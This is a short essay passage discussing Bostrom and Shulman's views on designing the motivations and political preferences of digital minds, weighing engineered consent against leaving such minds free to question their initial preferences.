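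Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to design an AI system with particular motivations. They could point out that every developer has to give a mind some preferences, and that preferences left to chance or the market would not be freely chosen either. Parents and schools also shape future voters, but parents have much less control than a developer might, and children often grow up to disagree with them. Bostrom and Shulman recognise part of this problem. They warn that engineered consent is not a reliable safeguard, and that people should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

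The objection is much stronger against designing political opinions than against avoiding extreme desires. A mind that does not want to copy itself without limit can still vote against its makers on taxes, hospitals or who owns the grid, whereas one that supports whatever its makers want gives them another vote without adding an independent judgement. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially choices that could remove the desire to reverse them. On that advice, developers should leave digital citizens able to question the preferences they started with, even though some might then come into conflict with humans.
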